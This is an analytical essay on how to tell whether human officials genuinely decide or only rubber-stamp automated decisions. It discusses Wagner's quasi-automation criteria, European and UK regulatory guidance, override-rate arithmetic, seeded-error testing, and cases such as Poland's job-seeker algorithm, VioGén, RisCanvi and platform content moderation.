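The most useful record is the history of each entry, which should show what the official first typed, what score appeared, what the official changed and when. Frequent changes in cases that first scored 50, 51 or 52 would be a strong sign of steering, especially if officials seldom changed cases that scored 60. If the software keeps only the final version, an investigator can ask several officials to enter the same written case separately. Differences between their entries show how much discretion the form leaves, although officials may be more careful in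 a test than on a busy day.

Experienced staff may be willing to show their techniques, since Raso found that colleagues already knew about them. They are more likely to do so if managers promise to treat workarounds as evidence of a badly designed form, though that promise should not cover bribery or invented facts.

An agency cannot use this influence to argue that a human made the decision. According to *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the ICO, the British data protection regulator, a decision can still be solely automated if a person only enters the data. An official may therefore determine the result by how they fill in the form, even though the law treats the decision as solely automated.

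## Criteria for telling nominal from substantive involvement

An official who reviews a program's output can in principle stop a wrong decision before it takes effect, unlike one who only enters data. Suppose a program proposes to refuse a man's rent subsidy because his record contains no address. One official opens the file, sees that the city keeps his address secret for his safety, and grants the subsidy. Another clicks "confirm" without looking because 60 more cases are waiting, yet an official's name appears on that decision too.

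The first official's involvement is substantive, meaning that the official can assess the case and change the outcome, and does so when warranted. Regulators call this "meaningful" involvement. The second official's involvement is nominal, because the official has a formal role but does not affect the outcome. If the agency includes the official only to confirm the program's output, the process is quasi-automation.

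### Wagner's argument

Wagner discusses laws that impose special duties on fully automated decisions. These laws rest on the assumption that a human who takes part actually checks the result. An organisation may therefore try to escape the duties by adding someone who approves whatever the program proposes. The citizen gets the same decision as before but may lose protections such as a right to an explanation.

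Adding a token human also changes who takes the blame. Wagner argues that the law usually assigns fault to either a human or a machine, and the official formally made the decision. A court or employer can then hold the official liable without examining the program. If nobody treats the program as the decision-maker, nobody has much reason to correct it, and the next citizen may get the same wrong result.

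The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts, according to the EDPB's October 2026 notice *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has appealed. A company facing such a fine might find it cheaper to hire people to approve each deactivation than to redesign the process.

European law is stricter on organisations than this argument may suggest. According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), European data protection authorities adopted guidelines on automated decisions in 2017 and revised them in 2018. Under the guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid the rules "by fabricating human involvement". Wagner acknowledges that the authorities share his concern.

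However, organisations are usually the first to assess their own processes, and they can get it wrong. The British regulator found that many employers described their recruitment tools as support for human decisions, though there was often no meaningful human involvement, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*.

One of Wagner's cases is a self-driving car whose driver must take over in an emergency. Studies he cites found that drivers need about 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 280 metres in 10 seconds and more than 800 metres in 30. A driver who gets three seconds' warning probably cannot prevent a crash, but may still be liable for it. Amateur drivers also have no training in the software's typical mistakes, such as misidentifying an object,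 which differ from human lapses of attention. Wagner concludes that the driver is there to reassure the public and to be liable after an accident. The comparison with public agencies is imperfect, because a benefits official seldom has to act within seconds unless the agency sets that pace.

### The seven criteria and the evidence for each

Wagner proposes seven criteria for recognising quasi-automation: time, qualification, liability, support, adaptation, access to information and agency. He gives them no weights or cut-offs, so an investigator has to judge how they combine.

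Quasi-automation is more likely when the official has little **time**. Someone who handles 140 cases in a seven-hour day has three minutes for each, which is too little if reading the file takes ten. The minimum time needed depends on the task. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (European Data Protection Supervisor, 2025) points out that confirming that a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether it shows an offence. The investigator should request caseload targets and logs of how long each case stayed open, then time some experienced officials doing a full check.

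**Qualification** should cover the program's weaknesses as well as the law. The investigator should request the job requirements and training materials, and check whether the training includes real examples of wrong outputs. The EDPS cites research in which exposing people to failures during training reduced automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It also describes a tool used in the Basque Country to estimate the risk of severe partner violence. Judges and police officers often lacked the training to interpret its scores, and sometimes followed its recommendations uncritically.

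Wagner treats heavy personal liability as a sign that the organisation may have included the official mainly to take the blame. The investigator should find out what happens to an official who wrongly overrides the program and to one who wrongly confirms its output. Contracts and disciplinary rules set out the formal consequences, but records of past errors are better evidence.

Wagner uses **support** to mean help with work that demands intense concentration or involves disturbing material, such as content moderation. In a benefits office, officials may need a lawyer or senior colleague they can consult about doubtful cases. Duty rosters and records of consultations can show whether they get this help.

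**Adaptation** concerns whether the designers built the system to serve the official or the official has to adjust to it. The best evidence is an on-screen demonstration and a list of the changes officials requested, with the outcome of each. The order in which information appears is particularly important. If the screen opens with "refuse" and the official must go through three menus to reach the file, the official starts from the program's output. The EDPS suggests that auditors examine whether reviewers would do better to record their own judgement before they see that output.

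**Access to information** means that the reviewer can see everything relevant, which may be more than the program used. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, gives the example of an algorithm that flags a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late. A reviewer who can see that the worker had a dentist's appointment may reject the flag, but one who sees only the clocking-in times has no reason to. The investigator should compare the program's data, what the official sees on screen and the full file, and ask whether officials may contact the person concerned.

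An explanation from the program cannot replace this access. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments for invented patients. Their choices were less accurate when they received a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation.

**Agency**, in Wagner's sense, requires both the authority to change the decision and regular use of it, so an investigator cannot establish it from the rules alone. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they received. Advisers were formally allowed to change the category. But according to the EDPS, they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to intervene, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

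The evidence to request is therefore the written authority, several recent cases in which an official used it, and any instructions from managers about overrides. Comparing the steps needed to agree and to disagree also helps. If agreement takes one click but disagreement requires a written justification and a supervisor's approval, a busy official has a strong incentive to agree.

Officials can find it especially hard to justify a judgement in writing when it rests on experience. The Dutch Data Protection Authority imagines an interviewer who thinks a job applicant lacks leadership qualities, while the software has given the applicant a 9 based on a cover letter. The interviewer may begin to doubt a sound judgement because the score seems easier to defend.

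### What the regulators ask for

For human involvement to count under the European guidelines, someone with the authority and competence to change the decision must consider all the relevant data, and the review must be more than a "token gesture". These requirements cover three of Wagner's criteria: agency, qualification and access to information.

The Dutch authority's draft guide, published in March 2025, offers a longer set of questions under four headings: human, technology and design, process, and governance. The final guide, published that July, covers the same areas, according to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025). The draft warns against using the questions as a checklist, because some will not apply to every process and the circumstances of each case are decisive.

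The EDPS paper from September 2025 explicitly avoids interpreting the law. It takes four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues. The reviewer needs a means of intervening, the relevant information, the power to override, and intentions that fit the role. Wagner has no separate criterion for intentions, but they can matter a great deal. An official with plenty of time and full authority may still confirm doubtful refusals because the office rewards savings.

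The draft of 31 March 2026 from the ICO, the British regulator, is the most specific about when the review must happen. The ICO expects a person to review every decision before the organisation applies it, while the outcome can still change. Spot checks are not enough, because they leave some decisions unreviewed. Designing the system does not count either, because it happens long before there is a particular case to decide. The organisation should also record how the person took part.

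| Criterion | European guidelines | Dutch draft, with its heading | EU supervisor's paper | UK draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Not specified | Workload (process) | Enough time for the kind of decision | No minimum specified |
| Qualification | Competence to change the decision | Competence (human); training (governance) | Expertise, and training that includes system failures | Ability to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks |
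| Liability | Not specified | No separate topic | Reviewers should not become scapegoats | Not specified |
| Support | Not specified | Support (process) | Stable contracts, fair wages and healthy hours | Not specified |
| Adaptation | Not specified | Interface, amount and order of data (technology and design) | An interface that encourages critical thinking | Not specified |
| Access to information | All relevant data | All relevant factors (human) | Information needed to understand and evaluate the output | Relevant data and factors behind the decision |
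| Agency | Authority to change the decision | Discretion (human); authority (process) | Power and technical means to override | Authority to alter the decision, with a review in every case before it takes effect |

The ICO's guidance on automated decisions was still not final in mid-November 2026. The consultation closed on 29 May, and the ICO scheduled the final version for winter 2026. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, refers to the guidance as forthcoming. The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026), so it may help to search for the final version under that name too.

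If the requirement to review every case survives, it will matter most to agencies that check samples. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions and officials carefully review 1,000 of them before they take effect. Those officials might satisfy all of Wagner's criteria, but under the UK draft the other 9,000 decisions would still be solely automated. This seems right from the citizen's point of view, because a careful review of one person's case doesn't correct an error in another's. Sampling can still help an agency find faults in the program, although the EDPS warns that checks on past decisions may come too late to prevent harm and may miss errors that affect particular groups.

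The exclusion of system design also matters, because designers may have influenced the outcome more than anyone else. An investigator should therefore record who chose the rule separately from who, if anyone, decided the case.

### How the criteria can mislead

Some of the seven criteria describe what a reviewer needs to influence a decision, while others are only signs that the reviewer may lack influence. A reviewer can't properly review a case without authority, relevant information, enough time and basic competence, so a serious lack of any one of these makes the involvement nominal. Poor support and an awkward system make a proper review less likely but do not rule it out.

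Officials can have good working conditions and still have no influence over decisions. An official with a law degree, an hour for each case and a helpful supervisor would do well on several criteria, but would decide nothing if they could not change the result on the screen. Similarly, in 2020 the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but according to the EDPS, the group could not change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

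Expertise does not guarantee substantive involvement either. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. The investigator should treat training certificates as evidence that officials are able to catch mistakes, and seek separate evidence that they do so in practice.

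Wagner's requirement that the human disagree regularly can make substantive involvement look nominal. If a program is right in 99 of 100 cases, a perfect reviewer will disagree with it only once. The EDPS mentions an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95 percent of cases. That figure could reflect an accurate system, excessive trust or some of both. A low rate of disagreement is a good reason to examine the cases more closely, but it cannot show that involvement is nominal without evidence about how often the program is wrong.

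Frequent disagreement can be a misleading sign of substantive involvement, because an official may change correct results for bad reasons. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran experiments in which 1,400 professionals made recruitment and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system that was not. According to the EDPS, the participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests before fairness.

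A human can influence a decision without improving it. The EDPS defines "meaningful" oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions, while the UK draft's test is whether the human has real control over the outcome. The UK test is more useful for finding out who decides. Under the EDPS definition, the officials who chose Dutch students for home visits would not count as meaningfully involved, because their influence made the selection more unequal.

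### Liability and the moral crumple zone

Liability is the least reliable of Wagner's criteria when taken alone. A surgeon can face heavy liability and still control the operation. Wagner argues that people with more agency should accept more liability, so heavy liability may reflect real power. It is suspicious when the person has little control over the outcome. Even then, it is usually a symptom of quasi-automation rather than its cause, since removing an official's liability would not give them more time or authority.

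Uneven liability is an exception because it can change what officials do. The EDPS notes that people may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if its recommendation later proves correct. Suppose an agency disciplines officials who wrongly reject a fraud warning but never those who wrongly accept one. A cautious official will accept doubtful warnings even with full authority to reject them.

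The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. Elish compares this to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside, except that the human operator protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

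Elish's idea mainly concerns what happens after a failure, whereas Wagner uses liability to recognise a weak human role beforehand. In a passage quoted by the EDPS, Elish also explains why the human may fail. People do badly when they have to take over at the last minute in an emergency, as the pilots did in an Air France crash. An organisation that relies on such a takeover gives the operator a task that people are known to perform badly, and may blame the operator for the result.

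Responsibility is sometimes shared. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. American investigators found that her distraction had impaired her ability to act, and that Uber's system did not adequately ensure that she was supervising the car. The driver was partly to blame, but punishing her alone would have left the next driver with the same badly designed task.

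In a public agency, the best evidence of whether an official's involvement was nominal is what managers did after a serious mistake. If they reprimanded the official who confirmed a wrong refusal but never examined the program that proposed it, the official was probably serving as a moral crumple zone. This doesn't require proof that anyone planned it, since an agency may add a reviewer in good faith, then gradually increase the caseload until the reviewer can do little except sign.

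Wagner prefers European aviation law's approach. A 2014 regulation on reporting safety incidents calls for a "just culture", which protects front-line staff from punishment for actions that match their training and experience, but not for gross negligence or wilful violations. With this protection, an official can report that the program keeps producing wrong refusals without first having to explain why they signed some of them.

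### Why a matter of degree needs a yes-or-no answer

Wagner presents most of his criteria as matters of degree. Quasi-automation is more likely when reviewers have less time or weaker qualifications, but no threshold separates nominal from substantive review. Aviation and the car industry classify systems by their level of automation for a similar reason. Data protection law instead distinguishes solely automated decisions from all others, and a citizen's rights can depend on that classification.

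An investigator can remove part of the difficulty by assessing each route separately. Suppose an official spends 20 minutes on every proposed refusal but confirms proposed approvals in batches of 50 without opening them. The official's involvement is substantive in the refusals and nominal in the approvals. The UK draft points towards this approach because it applies its criteria to each decision about a person.

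Some cases will remain borderline, such as when an official spends two minutes on a file, reading the main document but skipping the attachments. Someone still has to judge whether that was enough, based on what the attachments could have changed. Two minutes may be enough for a parking permit that depends on one address, but not for a disability benefit that depends on several medical reports.

When people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS proposes a presumption of automation, meaning that the organisation should treat the system as if it operated alone and build in effective oversight. An agency could extend this to unclear cases and treat a decision as automated until it has evidence of a real review. If it wrongly treats a decision as automated, it provides some unnecessary explanations and reviews, but if it wrongly assumes that the review was real, a citizen may lose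 protections that the law intended them to have.

Such a presumption gives an agency less reason to pay for careful reviews if it has to treat its decisions as automated however well its officials work. The agency should therefore be able to rebut the presumption with evidence from actual cases, such as the files officials opened, the facts they added and the proposals they rejected. A job description that gives the official "final responsibility" should not be enough, because the Polish advisers had formal authority too.

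## Measuring whether the official decides

An agency that wants to prove its officials' reviews are genuine can measure how long they spend on each case, how often they change the program's output, and how many known mistakes they catch. The first two figures usually come from the agency's logs. The third requires a test, because logs don't record which mistakes an official missed.

### Time per case

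An official who confirms 400 proposed decisions in a 7.5-hour day has an average of 67.5 seconds for each, even without breaks. If an experienced colleague needs ten minutes for a full check, the official could fully check at most 45 cases, or 11 percent, and would then have no time for the other 355.

An average can hide large differences between cases, so the investigator should ask for the time spent on each one. An official who confirms 360 cases in ten seconds each still has nearly ten minutes for each of the remaining 40. That may be sensible, depending on who or what selected the 40.

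The Dutch Data Protection Authority suggests measuring how long a full check takes by going through the process several times with reviewers, using invented data if necessary. A short time can rule out a careful review, but a long one doesn't prove that a review took place, since the official may leave the file open while doing something else.

Officials can have very little time to decide, as the Polish algorithm for sorting job seekers shows. The computer answered eight of its 24 questions from existing records, and a counsellor had to answer the other 16 after interviewing the job seeker. According to ministry statistics that Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, the average interview in December 2014 lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each of the 16 questions. In 2015, 69 percent of interviews took four minutes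 or less. The researchers suspect that counsellors never asked some of the questions. About a third of job seekers ended up in the lowest category, which excluded them from most programmes, and they had no right of appeal.

### The override rate

The override rate is the share of machine outputs that the human reviewer changes. It depends on the machine's error rate (e), the share of errors that the official catches (d) and the share of correct outputs that the official wrongly changes (f). The override rate (r) is:

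r = e·d + (1 − e)·f

Suppose a machine decides 1,000 cases and gets 10 percent of them wrong. The official corrects half of the 100 errors and wrongly changes 2 percent of the 900 correct outputs. That makes 50 correct changes and 18 wrong ones, an override rate of 6.8 percent. Since 50 of the original errors remain and the official has added 18, the number of wrong decisions falls from 100 to 68.

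Most agencies know only r. Suppose it is 0.5 percent, or five changes in 1,000 cases. If the machine is wrong in 10 percent of cases, the official has caught at most five errors out of 100, even if every change was right. In general, d cannot be higher than r divided by e. But if the machine is wrong in only 0.5 percent of cases, there are five errors, and the same override rate could mean that the official caught all five or that the official missed them all and changed five correct outputs instead.

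This is why Wagner's agency criterion, regular disagreement with the machine, has to be used with an estimate of the machine's error rate. To estimate it, the investigator can ask experienced officials to decide a random sample of cases from the full files, without seeing the machine's output. Suppose their decisions show that the machine was wrong in 30 of 300 cases, or 10 percent. The 95 percent interval, which allows for chance in the sample, is about 7 to 14 percent. Even if the true error rate is only 7 percent, officials who override the machine in 0.5 percent of cases catch at most about one error in 14. The experienced officials can make mistakes too, so somebody should recheck each case where they disagree with the machine.

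The investigator also needs to know how the agency calculates its override rate. Suppose a program proposes 9,000 approvals and 1,000 refusals, and officials change 50 refusals and no approvals. The override rate is 0.5 percent of all cases but 5 percent of refusals. An agency may also leave out hidden overrides, in which an official changed the inputs until the program gave a different result.

A high override rate does not prove better decisions, because the official may be changing correct outputs.

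### Override rates in Poland, Spain and Catalonia

Polish counsellors changed the category the algorithm assigned in only 0.58 percent of cases, according to a 2015 ministry figure that Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report. Yet 49.3 percent of counsellors had changed a category at least once. The two figures are compatible because the average counsellor was responsible for 234 unemployed people in 2014, and 0.58 percent of 234 is between one and two changes per counsellor.

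Counsellors had good reasons not to change the categories. They had to type a justification, which the ministry could check, and the software displayed a green warning that it recorded every change. The Dutch Data Protection Authority cites an adviser who recalled a trainer telling staff not to correct the categories because they would have to explain the corrections to the ministry. A later article, *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022), found that officials seldom overrode the algorithm even though they were critical of it, and that some worked around it without openly correcting it.

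The figure of 0.58 percent therefore understates the counsellors' influence. The form's list of 22 possible obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness. Some counsellors picked the nearest answer, while others made sure that a homeless person ended up in the lowest category whatever the score. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) also reports that many clerks let the computer decide, others treated its result as one part of a broader assessment, and some adjusted the category to what the job seeker wanted.

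It would also be hard to estimate an error rate for the Polish system. The law named the three categories but did not say how to choose between them, so only the algorithm defined the correct category. An investigator could check whether counsellors had entered the facts accurately, but could not compare the assigned category with a legal rule.

The 95 percent agreement rate for VioGén, the Spanish domestic-violence system, means that officers override it in 5 percent of cases. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* traces the figure to a 2014 study, so it may describe how officers behaved more than a decade ago. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an external audit that began in 2021, gives the same percentage, but its source needs checking before it can count as a second measurement.

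According to AlgorithmWatch, officers who see a higher risk can raise the score by hand. If they can only raise it, their overrides can correct only scores that are too low. Suppose VioGén's score was too low for 10 percent of women. With a 5 percent override rate, officers could have corrected at most half of those errors.

Missing such an error can have terrible consequences. In Madrid in 2022, police accepted a "low risk" score for Lobna Hemid, and her attacker killed her seven weeks later. Techdirt's *Spain Is Using AI For Domestic Violence Risk Assessment* (2024) quotes a press investigation of such cases, which found that roughly 8 percent of women rated at negligible risk and 14 percent of those rated at low risk had reported being harmed again. These percentages are not error rates, because some women will be attacked even if "low" describes their risk correctly, and police protection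 may prevent attacks on women correctly rated at high risk.

Prison staff in Catalonia use the RisCanvi algorithm to estimate an inmate's risk of reoffending. Justice professionals make the final decision on parole, but their evaluation seems to match the algorithm's in "the great majority" of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*. Eticas also concludes that people mostly seem to accept the algorithm's evaluation by default. These descriptions are too vague to use in the formula. If the algorithm were wrong in 10 percent of cases, professionals who agreed with it 99 percent of the time would have caught at most a tenth of its errors, while those who agreed 90 percent of the time could have caught all of them.

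Evidence about RisCanvi's accuracy is limited too. Eticas cites an official study in which 42.7 percent of prisoners rated at medium or high risk of a violent offence did not reoffend. It covered only 410 prisoners, all temporarily released in 2010, and the algorithm has changed since. Euronews (2024) reports that a newer audit by the Spanish firm Dribia, which used data from 2015 to 2020, found no serious discrimination by age, gender or nationality. But the algorithm failed to detect that inmates under 30 who had been violent in prison were likely to reoffend. A good test of the professionals would be to give them such an inmate's file with a low score and see whether they notice the problem or accept the score.

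### The seeded-error test

A seeded-error test extends this idea to many cases. The agency places known mistakes among real cases and counts how many the reviewers catch. The EDPS describes a similar practice at airports, called Threat Image Projection. Software adds fictional weapons or other threats to X-ray images at unpredictable intervals, then shows screeners whether they spotted them. The Dutch Data Protection Authority suggests that organisations regularly give reviewers misleading data or outputs, a practice it calls "mystery shopping".

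An agency could run the test in five steps:

1. Collect cases in which the right result is known, such as decisions that the agency reversed on appeal, and give each one a wrong output.
2. Add some cases with correct outputs, to measure how often officials change those wrongly.
3. Mix both kinds into the normal work of several officials over several weeks.
4. Block the test decisions from taking effect, so that nobody loses a benefit because of the test.
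5. Count a mistake as caught only if the official corrects it or refers the case to someone else because of it.

Suppose an agency's override rate is 0.5 percent, and its officials catch 6 of 60 planted errors. That is 10 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 5 to 20 percent, which rules out the explanation that the machine rarely errs and officials reliably catch the errors it makes. If they had caught 57 of the 60, the interval would be about 86 to 98 percent, and the low override rate would probably reflect an accurate machine.

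Smaller tests are much less informative. Two errors caught out of 20 is also 10 percent, but the interval runs from about 3 to 30 percent. The calculation also assumes that the results are independent. If two officials handle all 60 errors, the test mainly measures those two people.

The planted errors should be about as rare as real ones. The EDPS notes that people become less vigilant when a system seldom fails, so an official who meets 60 errors in 600 cases may become more alert than usual and catch a larger share of them than in normal work. With one planted error per 100 cases, an official who handles 400 cases a day would need 15 working days to see 60 of them.

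The choice of mistakes matters just as much. An official may easily spot a misplaced comma that turns an ordinary payment into a huge one, yet miss a misreading of the law because their training taught the same one. The agency should report the catch rate for each type of mistake, because an overall rate of 50 percent could mean that officials catch every typing error and no legal errors.

Risk scores need a different approach, because a prediction can be reasonable and still not come true. One option is to plant factual errors, such as a score calculated from another person's record. Another is to use old cases with known outcomes. Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024), in *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, asked people to predict whether former prisoners would commit a new crime and return to prison, using a machine-learning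 version of RisCanvi as support. An agency can use old cases like these to compare the predictions officials make with and without the algorithm against what happened.

Officials may resent secret tests. The Dutch Data Protection Authority warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm openly. Managers can reduce this risk by telling officials that tests take place, but not when, and by using the results to change caseloads or screens rather than to punish individuals.

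### What experiments with officials add

Experiments can separate causes that an agency's own figures mix together. One possible cause is that people trust advice more when it comes from a machine. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this by giving participants a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. They found no evidence of automation bias, which in this design would have meant following the algorithm more than the expert.

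In a second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance, whether from an algorithm or an expert, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The researchers call this selective adherence. They found neither pattern in a third experiment, with 1,345 Dutch civil servants. It took place shortly after a scandal over the Dutch authorities' discriminatory use of an algorithm in childcare benefits, and the researchers thought the scandal had made officials more aware of discrimination.

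These results do not show that officials in real offices review outputs properly. Someone who accepts every draft, whether from a colleague or a computer, shows no preference for the computer but still decides nothing. The participants also had no queue of 400 cases and no supervisor asking for explanations. The experiments are more useful as a warning that averages can hide differences between groups. If officials catch 50 of 100 wrong refusals for one ethnic group and 20 of 100 for another, the overall catch rate is 35 percent. An agency can look for such a difference by planting the same error in pairs of files that differ only in the applicant's name.

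Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested Dutch police officers with a realistic mock system for predictive policing. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explanations of the recommendations did not increase their trust. This is good evidence that officers don't follow a machine blindly. It also means that an officer who agrees with a recommendation may have been persuaded by it or may have reached the same view alone. An agency can distinguish these cases by having officials sometimes record their own decision before seeing the output, then counting how often they change it.

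The EDPS reports that in the Joint Research Centre's 2025 experiments on recruitment and lending, professionals put their company's interests first even when those interests were only implicit. Public officials probably respond to such pressure too. A benefits agency that needs to save money should test its officials with planted wrong refusals as well as wrong approvals, because they may be much better at catching the wrong approvals, which cost the agency money.

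None of these experiments reproduces years of routine. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, published in Tech Policy Press, argues that people gradually lose the ability to detect errors when they repeatedly see helpful outputs, especially if questioning the system seems more trouble than it is worth. The Polish counsellors' fear of having to explain themselves to the ministry is another pressure that a short experiment would miss. An agency should use experiments to decide what to test, then test its own officials at their normal workload.

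### What happens as machines become more accurate

A more accurate machine makes the override rate harder to interpret. The table shows what happens in 10,000 cases as the machine improves, assuming the official always catches half of its errors and wrongly changes 2 percent of its correct outputs.

| Machine's error rate | Wrong outputs before review | Override rate | Share of overrides that are right | Wrong decisions after review |
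|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 6.8% | 74% | 680 |
| 1% | 100 | 2.5% | 20% | 248 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 2.0% | 2% | 205 |

The official prevents 320 wrong decisions with the first machine but adds 148 with the second, which produces more correct outputs that the official can change by mistake. A review reduces errors only if e·d is greater than (1 − e)·f. When the machine is wrong in 1 percent of cases, even an official who catches every error will add more errors than they remove if they wrongly change more than about 1 percent of correct outputs.

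An official who never changes a correct output avoids this problem, but their override rate falls in proportion to the machine's error rate. If they catch half the errors, and the error rate drops from 10 percent to 1 percent and then to 0.1 percent, their override rate drops from 5 percent to 0.5 percent and then to 0.05 percent, although they are as careful as before. An agency that sets a minimum override rate would push such an official to change correct outputs.

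A full check takes as long when the machine is wrong once in a thousand cases as when it is wrong once in ten, because the official has to read the same file. Managers may still raise the caseload because officials rarely find errors, which leaves them less time to catch the few that remain.

The seeded-error test still works when natural errors are rare, because the agency decides how many errors to plant. It also becomes more necessary, since at an error rate of 0.1 percent an agency would have to recheck about 60,000 cases to find 60 natural errors. But the test becomes harder to run well. One planted error per 100 cases would be ten times the natural rate, so officials would probably be more alert than usual. The remaining natural errors may also be unusual ones that the designers did not foresee, and testers will struggle to invent convincing copies. A high catch rate on familiar mistakes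 would then be weak evidence of how officials handle new ones, so the agency should keep adding errors from recent complaints and appeals.

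## Applying the test to content moderators

Content moderators decide whether posts on social media break a platform's rules. They work for companies rather than public agencies, but Wagner used Facebook's moderators as one of his original cases of quasi-automation. European law requires large platforms to publish figures on how far they automate this work, so outsiders can check part of his argument.

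### The path of one post

Suppose a woman's former partner sends her the message "I will kill you", and she posts a screenshot on Facebook to warn her friends. Her post contains the same words as his threat, but she is using them as evidence of it.

Software examines the post first. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which covers the European Union from January to June 2025, describes the process. One program compares the post with text, images and videos that the company has already found to break its rules, and usually removes close copies. An AI system looks for new violations and may leave the post alone, demote it so that fewer people see it, remove it, or send it to a moderator. Other users can also report the post.

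If the post goes to a moderator, software sets its place in the queue based on how severe the suspected violation is, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. In the earlier system that Wagner described, press coverage and complaints from judges or police officers also affected the order. Anecdotal reports suggested that dozens of users had to complain before anyone at Facebook looked at a post, except in urgent cases such as self-harm.

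Software can also take a post out of the queue. TechRound reports that Meta's language models do this when they classify a post as harmless with high confidence, so no moderator checks the decision to leave it up. Demotion involves people even less. Facebook reported demotions in nine categories, and software made all the demotions in seven of them.

A moderator who opens the screenshot may have a few seconds to decide. In Wagner's account, another program then checks the decision for validity and consistency. If the post comes down, the woman can appeal. If software removed it without sending it to a moderator, a person may first see it on appeal.

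### Wagner's evidence from 2018 and earlier

Wagner argues that Facebook included moderators partly to suggest that people were in control, even though algorithms chose the cases and checked the answers. He accepts that the company also needed them for work it could not yet automate.

His strongest evidence is about how little time moderators have. According to reports from 2012 to 2016, they had a few seconds for each item, and according to a 2017 account, workers in the Philippines handled thousands of cases a day. Someone who handles 2,000 cases in an eight-hour shift has 14.4 seconds for each. That is enough time to recognise pornography, but probably not to work out who threatened whom in a screenshot.

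The same workers earned a few dollars an hour, and Wagner thought such pay would not attract people with legal or technical qualifications. Training could be short and distressing. The Institute of Network Cultures' *Full Automation, Full Fantasy* quotes an account of a trainee at Cognizant, a Facebook contractor, who had begun having panic attacks after watching a video of a man dying. She had trained for three and a half weeks and was a few days from starting full-time work.

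NYU Stern (2024) found that, several years later, outsourced moderators still often did not get the counselling and medical care they needed. It also found that Facebook had expanded into some countries without enough moderators who understood the local languages and cultures. Moderators who cannot read a post lack access to the information they need to judge it.

On adaptation, the moderator has to fit the system, because software sets the order of the work and the standard for checking it. That standard also affects agency. A moderator may believe that the woman's screenshot should stay up but expect the checker to count "remove" as the right answer. If moderators can lose their jobs over low accuracy scores, they have a reason to predict the checker's answer instead of giving their own. NYU Stern reports that disputes with quality-control reviewers took up time and attention, which suggests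 that moderators did at least contest their scores.

The liability criterion fits moderators badly, because Wagner offers no evidence that they are personally liable for their mistakes.

His case is therefore good on working conditions but incomplete on agency, because he doesn't report how often moderators rejected what the software had flagged. Without that figure, it is hard to know whether they were confirming its output or correcting it.

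### Staff cuts and language models

Working conditions may matter less now, because platforms are removing moderators from many decisions. Meta (2026) announced in March that more advanced AI would take over work such as repetitive reviews of graphic content, and that it would rely less on outside contractors. By June, language models had replaced half of all its requests for human review, according to a Financial Times report summarised in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta planned to raise that share to 90% for some types of content by the end of the year.

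TikTok's staff has shrunk as well. It had 6,354 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2024. Euronews reported that six were dedicated to Estonian at the time and none to Irish or Maltese. By the first half of 2026, the total had fallen 41 percent to 3,738, according to Social Media Today, although this was 64 more than in the previous half-year. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that TikTok also announced plans in August 2025 to lay off hundreds of moderators in London. AI does not explain every lost job. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reports that layoffs in Ireland and Spain affected hundreds of workers while the platforms moved some of the work elsewhere.

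The cuts weaken one part of Wagner's argument, because a company that employed moderators mainly to suggest human control would have a reason to keep them, or at least to replace them quietly. But Meta promised in its March announcement that people would "remain at the center of our approach", which is the kind of reassurance he had in mind.

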